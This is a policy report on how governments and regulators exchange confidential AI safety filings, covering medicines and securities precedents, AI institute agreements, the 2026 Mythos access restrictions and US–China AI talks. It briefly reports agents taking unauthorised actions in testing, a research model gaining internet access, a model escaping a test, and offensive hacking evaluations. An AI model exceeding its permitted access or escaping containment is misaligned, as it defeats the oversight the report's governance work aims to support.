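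Outsiders can infer bad results from a company's silence only under strict conditions. They must know that the company has a score, and the company must be able to publish it credibly and with few drawbacks. These conditions often don't hold for AI developers. A company that has never tested its model for biological risks has no result to hide, and one that has tested it might keep quiet because the details would help competitors or attackers. The silence of many Chinese developers about severe risks is therefore a reason for some concern, but it does not show that their results were bad.

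An outsider can infer nothing from a regulator's silence when the law forbids disclosure. The AI Office must protect trade secrets whether a model report is reassuring or alarming. If it would stay silent in every case, serious or not, a ministry that put the chance of a serious case at 10% should leave its estimate there. The same is true of OES and its incident reports. In the United States, the federal testing center stopped publishing its evaluations after the White House imposed restrictions, so readers cannot assume that the models it tested later did badly.

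Developers usually have more freedom to speak than regulators do. Suppose a company that is free to publish stays silent in 90% of serious cases and 50% of others. An observer who had put the chance of a serious failure at 10% would raise that estimate to about 17% after the company stayed silent. A foreign ministry should therefore pay more attention to a developer's silence than to a regulator's, after checking that no secrecy law or government contract prevents the developer from speaking.

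A regulator's silence can reveal more if it has answered similar questions before. In September the Commission confirmed that it had a report on the wiki takeover, and later that it had no formal report on RubyGems. If it refuses to answer a similar question about the next incident, journalists and foreign officials will wonder what is different. It could avoid this by never commenting on reports, even harmless ones, but then the public would not learn whether companies were reporting at all.

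## How do regulators in different countries exchange confidential information?

Regulators in other industries send each other confidential files thousands of times a year, often under agreements that no court can enforce. Governments have also signed agreements on AI safety, but these cover test methods and general findings. None of their published descriptions mentions developers' confidential filings to regulators.

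### Five ways to permit an exchange

The table starts with the weakest promise between governments. The waiver comes last because the permission comes from the company that owns the secret, not from a government.

| Instrument | Example | What may pass | What happens after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Non-binding memorandum** | Securities regulators, 2002 | Whatever the text lists and each country's law allows | Consultation, then possible expulsion |
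| **Administrative arrangement** | AI Office and Singapore, 2024 | Usually expertise, methods and general findings | A complaint, or an end to cooperation |
| **Confidentiality commitment** | EU and US medicines regulators, 2017 | Specified kinds of confidential file, if the sender chooses | A pause in sharing, recovery of copies, possible termination |
| **Binding agreement** | EU–US mutual recognition, 1998 | What the treaty specifies, sometimes as a duty | A formal claim, or suspension of the treaty |
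| **Company waiver** | A drug maker's written authorisation | Only what the company permits | The company refuses next time, or sues if it has a contract |

Memorandums and administrative arrangements are often hard to tell apart. Both record what officials intend to do and normally create no obligations under international law. Some governments promise even less, as in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which is only a statement of intent covering AI security, computing and defence.

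A confidentiality commitment is narrower and more useful for sharing files. A regulator that signs one states that it has the legal power to keep a foreign counterpart's information secret and promises to do so. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) needs one before it can send non-public information to a foreign regulator, but a commitment never obliges either side to send anything, according to the FDA's *Confidentiality Commitments* page.

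The FDA's staff guide *Confidentiality Commitments; Responding to Unauthorized Disclosure of Non-Public Information* (2023) explains what happens when a foreign regulator leaks information the FDA has shared. The regulator should tell the FDA within a day of discovering the leak. The FDA decides whether to stop sharing while it investigates, and asks the regulator to have the leaked copies returned or destroyed. The regulator also informs the company whose information was disclosed. If the FDA no longer trusts the regulator, it can end the confidentiality commitment. FDA employees who leak information can face criminal penalties and the company can seek damages from the agency, but a company harmed by a foreign regulator would have to seek a remedy under foreign law.

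These measures do more to protect information shared in the future than information that has already leaked. For example, if a foreign official revealed a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, ending the agreement would not make the technique secret again.

Waivers avoid some of this difficulty. The Pink Sheet's *CONFIDENTIAL INFORMATION RELEASE MAY REQUIRE WRITTEN AUTHORIZATION* describes a rule the FDA adopted in 1993 on sharing safety and quality information with foreign officials. The foreign government had to promise confidentiality and meet one of three further conditions, such as having the company's written authorisation. Waivers are also common in merger control, where companies let European and American officials discuss their files because they want quick and consistent decisions. An AI developer might agree to a waiver for the same reason if several governments were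 investigating one incident, but probably not if it expected a fine.

### The usual conditions

Regulators that share confidential information generally want the recipient to keep it secret, use it only for the stated purpose, get permission before passing it on, and offer the same in return.

Regulators differ in how much proof they need that a foreign government or regulator will keep information secret. A 2012 US law lets the FDA send trade secrets only to a government with both the legal authority and a "demonstrated ability" to protect them (quoted in Schwartz, 2017, *Another Brick in the Wall*). Securities regulators look mainly at the law. When one applies to join the *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding Concerning Consultation and Cooperation* (2002) of the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), a team of experienced regulators checks that the applicant's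 laws allow it to do what the memorandum requires, but not how well it has kept secrets.

The limits on use also vary. In a commitment published by the FDA, EU officials promised to use trade secrets from American factory inspections only for civil and administrative regulation. The securities memorandum is looser. A recipient may use the documents in a criminal prosecution or a public hearing related to its request, but needs the sender's consent for any other use. Under either rule, a government that obtained an AI test report to investigate a biological risk could not use it to help its own companies catch up.

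The ban on passing on files applies even between agencies of the same government. The FDA treats it as a breach if a foreign regulator shows a file to another agency that has not signed a commitment. EU officials may give the FDA's trade secrets to a national medicines regulator only if that regulator has its own arrangement with the FDA. A similar rule would be essential for AI, since developers would first ask whether the recipient's intelligence services could read their reports. There is an exception for courts, but a securities regulator that receives a legally enforceable demand for the documents must warn the sender before complying and claim whatever exemptions it can.

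As for reciprocity, the FDA gave the EU a matching commitment in 2017. Before that, the exchange had been unequal for years.

### Medicines: 21 years from treaty to full recognition

Medicines regulators from the EU and the United States sometimes inspected the same factory within a short period. In 1998 the EU and the United States signed a treaty that included an annex on relying on each other's inspections. They never fully implemented the annex, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026).

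The FDA exchanged letters on confidentiality with the European Commission's health department in 2005 and with the EMA in 2010. It shared some confidential information with European regulators but held back trade secrets. European regulators sent the FDA complete inspection reports and got redacted ones in return, which Schwartz says were of limited use in deciding whether to act against an American factory. The FDA had no statutory authority to share the redacted passages until 2012.

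Besides having legal authority, the EU and US had to assess each other's inspectors. They began in May 2014, according to EMA's *EU-US mutual recognition of inspections of medicines manufacturers enters operational phase* (2017). EU officials visited FDA offices and a laboratory, and applied the criteria they use for the EU's own member states. FDA staff observed European audits of national inspectorates, then reviewed each inspectorate's conflict-of-interest rules, training records and sample reports.

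The EU recognised the FDA's inspections in June 2017. In August the two sides announced that the FDA had certified that EU bodies could protect trade secrets, and in November the FDA recognised the first eight national inspectorates. It still needed a separate commitment from each country before it could send that country unredacted reports (Brennan, 2017, *EMA and FDA to Begin Sharing Commercially Confidential Information*). The FDA recognised the last of the 28 member states, Slovakia, in July 2019. The assessments took five years, according to Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised*.

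The system's scope is still limited. It has included veterinary medicines since 2023, but the FDA finished assessing the EU's veterinary authorities only in May 2026. It still excludes human vaccines and medicines in clinical trials. In exceptional cases, each side may inspect the other's factories itself.

An AI agreement could be quicker, because sending a file requires less trust than relying on another country's inspection. But the EU and the United States were allies with established inspection methods and an obvious reason to avoid duplicate work, and it still took them two decades. The exclusion of trial medicines is also a bad sign, because their closest equivalent is the unreleased AI model, which foreign governments know least about.

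### Securities: a non-binding agreement that regulators use

The securities memorandum grew much faster. Eight regulators signed in its first year, and 129 had signed by October 2022, according to IOSCO (2022). Information exchanges rose from 56 in 2003 to 5,532 in 2021. The memorandum has 131 signatories, according to the IOSCO work programme for 2026.

The text creates no legally binding obligations, but applicants must answer nine questions about their legal powers and supply the relevant laws before they can sign. IOSCO's *MoU FAQS* says an average application takes several months. A signatory must be able to obtain bank and brokerage records for a foreign regulator and identify the real owner of an account, and no domestic secrecy law may prevent this. Members whose laws fall short can go on a public list while they seek the missing powers.

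Once a regulator has signed, it can't refuse a request merely because the suspected conduct would be legal in its own country. It may refuse on grounds of public interest or essential national interest, but has to give reasons. If a signatory stops meeting the terms, IOSCO's senior officials can expel it after a hearing, but it must still keep the information it has received confidential.

IOSCO members also had a strong incentive to sign. Flanagan (2013) reported in September that IOSCO would suspend the voting rights of members that had not signed and remove them from its policy committees. No AI body has comparable leverage over national regulators.

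SFC's *IOSCO EMMOU*, a page from Hong Kong's securities regulator, describes a 2017 enhanced memorandum that covers some sensitive records missing from the original list. Signatories can share auditors' working papers and telephone and internet records, and can compel people to attend interviews. The enhanced memorandum had 30 signatories by May 2025, according to Securities Commission Malaysia's *SC Signs IOSCO's Enhanced Multilateral MOU for Greater Cross-Border Assistance*. That is less than a quarter of the number that have signed the original.

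The American and Chinese securities regulators have both signed the original memorandum, so strategic rivals can at least join the same system. But the memorandum did not settle their worst dispute. For more than a decade, China kept American inspectors from examining the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. China gave the inspectors access in 2022, after Congress threatened to remove the companies from American exchanges. Safety files on frontier models would probably be harder to exchange than audit papers, because the files describe what a rival's best technology can do.

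### What the AI agreements cover

| Agreement | Date | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| **UK–US** | April 2024 | Common approach to testing, joint tests, staff exchanges |
| **UK–Canada** | May 2024 | Testing expertise, research, secondments |
| **UK–Singapore** | November 2024 | Research, testing, standards |
| **EU–Singapore** | November 2024 | Best practices, joint tests, benchmarks, standards, research |
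| **UK–Australia** | May 2026 | Emerging capabilities and risks, testing practices, joint research |

The AI Office and Singapore's AI Safety Institute will exchange views on technological trends and information about the safety of general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *EU and Singapore strengthen cooperation on AI safety* (2024). The announcement does not mention company files or guarantees of confidentiality, so the AI Office would probably need a second agreement before it could send Singapore a model report.

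Britain's newest agreement, with Australia, is worded a little more broadly. According to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), it includes sharing information on emerging capabilities and risks. That could cover test results for a particular model, if the developer's contract with the British institute allowed it. But the agreement gives Australia no right to those results, and the Australian institute was still being set up in May 2026.

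The institutes also work together in a network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It held joint tests in San Francisco in November 2024 and in Paris in February 2025, and published a third exercise, on AI agents, in July 2025. The third exercise covered fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) reports that the AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests.

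The main purpose was to improve the testing methods, since small changes in a test's design can alter the results considerably. Knowing this helps a government reading a system card decide which details to ask about, but the government does not learn from it what a developer has filed in Brussels or Sacramento.

Joint testing can sometimes replace an exchange of files. The British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in December 2024. OpenAI gave both institutes access, so neither had to send the other the company's confidential information. This works only if the developer is willing to give each government access.

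### When one side can compel and the other must ask

The AI Office can demand documents and propose fines, while the British institute relies on developers to cooperate voluntarily. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) compares the two bodies and recommends that they cooperate closely on standards and on tests of released models. It also recommends that they share reported incidents but keep proprietary data and highly sensitive incidents, such as a cyberattack on an AI company, separate, mainly because each additional holder of a secret gives attackers another target.

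The difference in powers complicates sharing in both directions. If the British institute passed a developer's test results to the AI Office, the AI Office might use them in an enforcement case against the developer. The developer could respond by giving the institute less information. A promise not to use the results as evidence would only partly solve this, because the AI Office would still know what to ask for in its next information request.

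The AI Office in Brussels could not send confidential files directly to Britain's AI institute, because Article 78 allows it to send them only to regulators. Britain could name an existing regulator as the recipient and have the institute's staff advise it, but the confidentiality arrangement would have to let the regulator share the files with them. Securities regulators largely avoided this problem by admitting to their agreement only authorities that could obtain records and share them. An AI agreement with the same requirement would exclude most of the institutes in the network, which are the bodies best able to understand the files.

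A developer's waiver seems the most practical solution for now. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest a memorandum between the AI Office and the British institute. The memorandum could include a standard waiver form that lets developers decide case by case which test results the two bodies may discuss.

### Should the United States ask for the AI Office's files?

Arnold and Llerena argue that the United States should use Article 78's sharing clause because the AI Office will receive information that matters to American public safety and cybersecurity, and developers will already have borne most of the cost of producing it. They accept that the system would have upfront costs, but think it would improve American security without adding much regulation.

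The US government has a gap in its information about AI incidents. State laws probably did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI told the Commission about it privately. An arrangement for sharing confidential information between regulators could give the US government a second way to learn about such incidents.

For material from routine inspections, however, the 2012 medicines law lets the FDA share trade secrets only with a government that could have obtained them itself. The US government would not meet that condition for AI, because no federal body can currently compel a frontier developer to hand over its safety file. If the AI Office supplied one, the US government would receive information that Congress has not authorised it to demand from developers. American developers could fairly object, and some might put less in their European filings.

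The US federal government also has little to offer in return, since California probably can't send its incident reports abroad and federal test results come from voluntary agreements or a classified process. The EU tolerated an unequal exchange with the FDA for years, so the imbalance doesn't necessarily rule one out here. But it would be harder to defend to European companies such as Mistral, whose files might go to the home government of their largest competitors.

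Constantin reports that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers the incidents of 2026. A company that thought the AI Office had no right to its documents would object even more strongly to the Office sending them to another country.

Political conditions for an EU–US agreement on exchanging confidential information are poor, though they may be improving. The EU–US Trade and Technology Council, once the natural place to negotiate one, is no longer active. In April 2026 the Commission said it was discussing a new dialogue on digital technologies with Washington (Blablová, Němečková and colleagues, 2026, *How the EU cooperates its way into the global AI race*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a POLITICO report in which Virkkunen acknowledged American opposition to international AI rules but called for closer cooperation between national safety bodies. It might be easier to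 start with Japan, South Korea, Singapore or Canada, which already have digital partnerships with the EU.

Uuk says the EU also supports a plan, led by Finland and Norway and signed by 20 other countries, for an international AI safety monitor. Such a body would not by itself solve the problem of confidential files. According to the FDA's *Information Disclosure to Foreign Governments*, the agency may give companies' commercial secrets to international organisations only with the submitter's consent. AI regulators might well require the same.

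A narrower arrangement with the United States looks more realistic than general access to model reports. The 2012 law also allows the FDA to send trade secrets abroad to alert a government to a drug that is reasonably likely to cause death or serious harm, even if that government lacks the power to obtain them itself. An AI equivalent could cover warnings about an attack in progress or a newly discovered way around a model's safeguards, and exclude developers' plans and security measures. It would have made little difference to the Hugging Face breach, since OpenAI said it had contacted law enforcement and other authorities itself. It would matter more if a developer reported an incident to the EU but not to the US government.

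## Who is left out of allied sharing, and how do they read it?

An excluded state is outside a particular arrangement for sharing information or access to a model. China is the obvious example, but in June 2026 the US government briefly excluded every other country by barring foreigners from two models made by the American company Anthropic. European governments responded by negotiating for access and planning their own models. Many developing countries could already fall back on models they could download. China called for AI governance through the United Nations and agreed with the United States to set up a channel for warnings about AI incidents. The two governments' announcements at their November summit did not show that the channel was working.

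### Access to a model, to test results and to filings

News reports often conflate three kinds of government "access" to a model. A government that can run the model can ask it any question. One that receives test results learns what someone else found. One that receives company filings learns what the developer told a regulator, which may include plans that no outside test would reveal.

One form of access does not guarantee the others. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested several American models but receives no mandatory filings. The EU's AI Office is entitled to Anthropic's confidential model reports under the Code of Practice, but the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, needed months of talks before it could test Mythos 5, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

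*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, says developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access to their models because it is a regulator. The Office's power to demand access would not let a European bank use Mythos to look for flaws in its own software. RUSI treats this defensive use as a separate kind of access from government assessment and independent safety testing. Access for defensive use was a large part of what foreign governments wanted.

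The table shows how four governments stood in September 2026.

| | Running Mythos | Test results | Anthropic's confidential filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Yes, reportedly including version 5.1 before release | Its own, unpublished | Some go to California |
| **United Kingdom** | The preview version in April, but reportedly not 5.1 before release | Its own, partly published | None required |
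| **European Union** | Mythos 5 from September, but not 5.1 | ENISA's tests had just begun | Reports to the AI Office under the Code |
| **China** | No publicly known official access | Whatever others publish | None |

### Who decided who could use Mythos

Anthropic made the early decisions about access, which no law required. In April it gave Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities, only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of companies and agencies that would use it to repair their own systems and browsers. It also let the British institute test a preview version.

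The EU took longer to get an offer. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says Anthropic offered the EU access in early June, after weeks of negotiation. At the time, the company was planning a wider release, which Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* puts at 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries.

On 12 June, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States". Anthropic had released Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos 5 but with stronger safeguards, for general use three days earlier. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, foreign staff at American companies and allied cyber defenders. According to RUSI, the government cited national security and disagreed with Anthropic over a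 possible way around the model's safeguards.

The order was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, including Americans, because obeying it selectively would have been very difficult. The EU lost its offer within days of receiving it.

G7 leaders met in France during the suspension. Chatham House reports attempts there to renegotiate a "trusted partners" scheme that would give selected countries access to the most advanced AI. RUSI says the European leaders who met President Trump and the heads of AI companies did not discuss the June order, and that the meeting settled nothing. The White House and Anthropic began working on a way to judge how serious a flaw in a model is, which could at least make a future order easier to predict.

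On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a select group of large companies and agencies, all of them American. Four days later it lifted the restrictions on both models. But the Commerce Department can still withdraw access at its discretion, according to Axios. An ally that builds its cyber defences around an American model therefore has to plan for suddenly losing access to it.

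The September dispute was different because no known government order prompted it. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September. The Financial Times reported that the company had not given it to the British institute before the release, although comparable American organisations had received it. It said this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. British officials suspected that American companies were falling into line with the Trump administration. Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision, so the suspicion, though plausible, is unproven.

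| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| **April** | Glasswing members and the British institute got Mythos | Anthropic |
| **Early June** | The EU received an offer of access | Anthropic |
| **12 June** | Foreigners lost access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | US government |
| **13 June** | Everyone else lost access | Anthropic, in response to the order |
| **26 June** | Selected American organisations regained Mythos 5 | US government |
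| **30 June** | The export restrictions ended | US government |
| **1 July** | Fable 5 returned to users worldwide | Anthropic, once the government allowed it |
| **1 September** | Mythos 5.1 came out, reportedly without British testing | Apparently Anthropic |
| **September** | ENISA began testing Mythos 5 | Anthropic and the EU, after months of talks |

The British government played down the September dispute. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the previous week, before its release. The Next Web suggested watching the next launch to see whether Anthropic had made an exception or adopted a policy. Anthropic had a successor, Mythos 5.2, by November. If the institute had access to that model before launch, what happened in September will look like an exception.

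OpenAI does not seem to have followed Anthropic's example. On 1 December the British institute published results from testing GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards switched off. It could hardly have run that test without OpenAI's cooperation.

### What the British results told everyone else

China's cyber defenders could read the British institute's findings as easily as Canada's could. In April the institute reported that the Mythos preview was the first model to finish its 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to establish how reliable the model was, since the result is compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. Foreign governments could still see from the result that an AI model could now carry out a long attack by itself.

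The institute's December report, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, described a much harder test than the April one, which used a small, weakly defended network. The new network was hardened, and the testers had not planted a way in. Both OpenAI models compromised it in every run they completed, and both did original security research in the process. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, had never succeeded.

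A defence ministry with no access to any of these models could learn from the two reports how far AI hacking had advanced in eight months and how cheap it had become. It could also check OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for both models, because the institute said its result supported that rating.

The ministry would have to read the test conditions carefully. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the testers intended. Ordinary customers also cannot switch off OpenAI's safeguards, so the report does not establish that anyone with $168 can break into a well-defended company. A government cannot learn from a success rate which flaws to repair in its own systems, so it would still be worse off than a Glasswing member.

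The institute has published findings about how AI systems behave as well as what they can do. In August its testers found OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions in the laboratory. Developers have less reason to volunteer such findings than to share good benchmark scores.

Excluded states have a stake in whether allies get access, because they can read what those allies publish. When Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British institute, both Britain and China lost a likely source of published results. The American testing centre had stopped publishing by then, so readers abroad learned nothing from its early access to a model.

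### Should access stay among allies?

The security case for restriction is that a model that can break into networks is dangerous in the wrong hands, and each new organisation with access adds another chance of theft or carelessness. Lutnick's order rested on this kind of concern. RUSI criticises how the US government has handled access, but sees reasonable arguments for admitting users in tiers. A developer can vet experts, control the computers they use, and give only some of them a version without safeguards.

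Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a broader argument about competition, describing the American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using (Reuters, via AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). On that view, giving a rival early access would weaken the defence.

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change argued that even Britain might lose its access. He said Washington increasingly treats its AI lead as a security asset, so a British-led network of institutes that depends on early access to American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called any British strategy that relied on the institute for more than two years "unserious". He was predicting American policy more than defending it. Preston Byrne, a lawyer, was less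 sympathetic to Britain and suggested that its regulation of online speech had deprived it of earlier access to American software.

Lack of trust also makes it harder to share with rivals. In the first US–China talks on AI, in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. The Carnegie Endowment argues that Washington should again reject any deal that trades advanced chips for Chinese safety commitments. A government that expects its rival to bargain over every exchange has a reason to share with allies first.

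A small group can also move faster. The US government's early look at a model can already take 30 days. If each foreign institute needed its own agreement first, the model might be on sale before some of them had started. The EU's months of talks over Mythos suggest this is a realistic worry, even among allies.

Critics of the restrictions mostly worry about evidence. Chatham House argues that shutting out allies and foreign safety institutes does nothing to prepare the United States for a crisis such as an AI-enabled financial crash, and weakens the cooperation needed to handle one. It also points out that restricting a finished model just before release does not slow the development of the next one. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called withholding Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said the British institute had more overall capacity than its American counterpart.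 If he is right, Anthropic gave up some of the best testing available.

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute which depends on companies volunteering their models "has no teeth". He wants governments to make independent testing mandatory. Mandatory testing in Britain would probably help only with models that developers wanted to sell there. It could not have overridden the June order, which bound Anthropic under American law.

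The security argument seems strong for withholding the model itself, but much weaker for withholding test results. A government can keep Mythos from a rival and still publish how often it succeeded, at what cost and under what conditions, as long as it leaves out details that would help an attacker. The June order is hard to defend even on security grounds, because it cut off access for allied defenders along with everyone else. RUSI's complaint about the executive order also seems fair, since the American threshold is classified while the EU's right to inspect models rests on a published law.

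### Europe and the global South

The European Commission's public response was polite but firm. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said on 1 July that the EU looked forward to "intensifying" its discussions with Anthropic about joining Project Glasswing. In the meantime, he said, the EU had access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work. An EU delegation was then in the United States to prepare a technology dialogue that would probably cover frontier models, but Regnier said European law was "not up for negotiation".

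Europe has stayed partly aligned with the United States. A week before the restrictions ended, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of critical minerals and other inputs for AI. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs for the Canadian developer Cohere, believed governments had reached a common conclusion that they would work with the American system where they could and build around the rest.

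Some of that building had already begun. RUSI lists a European Commission package on technological sovereignty, and a plan by BAE Systems, Babcock, Thales UK and other companies to build Britain's first "fully sovereign" frontier model. Neither would soon replace Mythos, but a country with its own developer can at least inspect that developer's models without asking Washington.

Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, asked for his country to be included in allied sharing. He told Axios that it was "very important" to include trusted and strategic partners, so that countries applied similar standards instead of having them imposed. The Emirates has a better chance of being included than most countries outside the old alliances, because it already hosts American-backed data centres.

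Poorer countries have less to bargain with. RUSI expects restrictions on closed American models to push them further towards models they can download, and towards their own regional projects:

- Latam-GPT, which Chile's president announced in February 2026
- SEA-LION in Southeast Asia
- UlizaLlama in Africa
- Sarvam in South Asia

China could gain when other governments are left out of allied sharing. Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded family of models on Hugging Face, Singapore's national programme builds on it, and Huawei markets DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America. Governments that use these Chinese models can test them directly, so they may end up knowing more about them than about the American models they fear. They would still lack early warning of what the strongest closed models can do to their networks.

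Chatham House warned that a G7 scheme for trusted partners would deepen fears of a gap between countries with access and countries without it. It suggested that countries without access use the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, due to hold its first meeting in July, to cooperate among themselves and build a shared public picture of the risks. That picture would depend heavily on published tests, since a UN body cannot make an American or Chinese company hand over a model.

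### How China has responded

Chinese officials have an obvious reason to regard Mythos as a weapon. According to Chatham House, Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the US National Security Agency use it in cyber operations against adversaries. A Chinese official who read that in July, alongside the British test results, would be unlikely to see Project Glasswing as only an effort to repair software.

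In public, the Chinese government has talked more about rules than about Mythos. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) quotes foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun saying on 28 September that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI and that the system should be fair and equitable. In November, another spokesperson, Mao Ning, called for international cooperation and rejected political divisions in AI, according to EconoTimes' *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue* (2026).

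China also wants an institution of its own design. Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in July 2025. According to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), a foreign reporter at Guo's September briefing said China had recently founded it, but Guo's quoted reply did not mention the organisation. A body based in China would give excluded states somewhere to meet, but it could not give them access to American models. How much they learned about Chinese models would depend on Beijing, which has shown little sign of opening the CAC's files.

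The reporter also asked whether China was changing its position. China had long argued for a broad, multilateral approach that included ethical guidelines and human control of AI, but its new arrangement with Washington looked much more like the American preference for narrow safety warnings between a few parties. Guo answered that China had always taken a constructive and responsible part in global governance, without saying whether its position had changed.

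China has also begun to restrict exports, with new AI controls in autumn 2026. Its criticism of exclusive arrangements would be more persuasive abroad if its companies kept releasing their strongest models.

### What the US–China talks produced

The 2026 talks began with the leaders' summit in Beijing in May. Brookings (2026) reports that Bessent spoke afterwards of a protocol to keep AI models away from "nonstate actors", and that China's foreign ministry confirmed plans for a dialogue between the governments. By July, China wanted technical rather than political discussions, according to Quartz (2026). If so, it had moved towards the American approach of 2024.

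In Manhattan on 20 September, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, noted that the proposal left out chip export controls, which had divided the two sides in 2024. China Daily, in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), used common diplomatic language, calling the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive.

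The two presidents approved the channel in Washington later that week. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

The United States and China used different terms for the technology they agreed to discuss. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides would call it "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. The Chinese government's English statement, quoted alongside the American one in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "AI" throughout. The texts otherwise match closely. This difference is small, but neither text defines "incident", and a channel for urgent warnings needs both sides to mean the same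 thing by that word.

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead. A week after Bessent's speech, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

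Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Trump said he and Xi favoured at least minimum guardrails for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

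| Subject | What the governments announced | What remained unclear |
|---|---|---|
| **Incident channel** | Both agreed to it in September | What counts as an incident, who answers, what follows an alert |
| **AI dialogue** | Both expected an exchange in November | Whether officials held a separate session |
| **Testing practices** | Bessent expected an exchange | Whether it took place, and how detailed it would be |
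| **Guardrails** | Trump reported agreement on a minimum | What the minimum is |
| **Military AI** | Bessent reported agreement on human involvement | What counts as a major operation, and how either side could check |

The autumn talks produced an agreement to warn each other, but no confirmed exchange of safety information. None of the announcements mentions developers' confidential filings. Even if the two sides exchanged testing practices, China would learn how American officials test models, but not what they found in a particular one.

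A government also can't use the channel to warn about something it doesn't know. OpenAI's September pause, after a research model gained internet access, began on the day Bessent made his proposal. The company probably had no legal duty to tell any American authority about it. The CAC might likewise never hear of a Chinese model that escaped a test but caused no damage.

The US–China channel also leaves out every other government. If the United States warned China about a model, neither country would have to tell the EU or Brazil, even if the model was running on their networks too. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which many of the excluded governments will also attend.

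## Can confidential filings be leaked, stolen or forced into the open?

A government that gets nothing through official exchange may still see a confidential filing if a court or parliament forces its release, or if someone steals or leaks it. Courts and parliaments are slow and seldom release a company's secrets. Intruders have broken into regulators' filing systems before. Press leaks are quicker, but they tend to come from AI companies and usually reveal a decision or a finding rather than a whole file.

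### Requests for EU documents

Regulation 1049/2001, *Public access to European Parliament, Council and Commission documents* (European Parliament and Council, 2001), lets people request documents that the European Commission holds, including those that companies sent in. Applicants must be EU citizens, or people or organisations based in the EU, but they do not have to give a reason, according to the rules of procedure the Commission adopted in December 2024 (European Commission, 2024).

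A foreign ministry therefore has no right to apply, but a foreign company's European subsidiary does, and so does a lawyer who lives in Brussels. The EU General Court's *Judgment of the General Court (First Chamber)* (2026) concerns such a lawyer, Edward Batchelor, who represented ByteDance when it challenged a Commission decision to place it under the EU's rules for the largest digital platforms. The day after ByteDance sued, he asked for the Commission's internal communications about that decision. The Commission found 15 documents and released none. Comte (2026) reported in *ByteDance’s lawyer sees request for DMA documents rejected by EU judges* that the judges rejected his case because the documents fell under an exception that protects court proceedings. An AI company's lawyers would probably get the same answer while the company was fighting the Commission in court.

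Under the regulation's other exceptions, the Commission must refuse a request if disclosure would harm public security, defence or international relations, however strong the public interest. It must also refuse if disclosure would harm an investigation or a company's commercial interests, unless a public interest in disclosure outweighs the harm.

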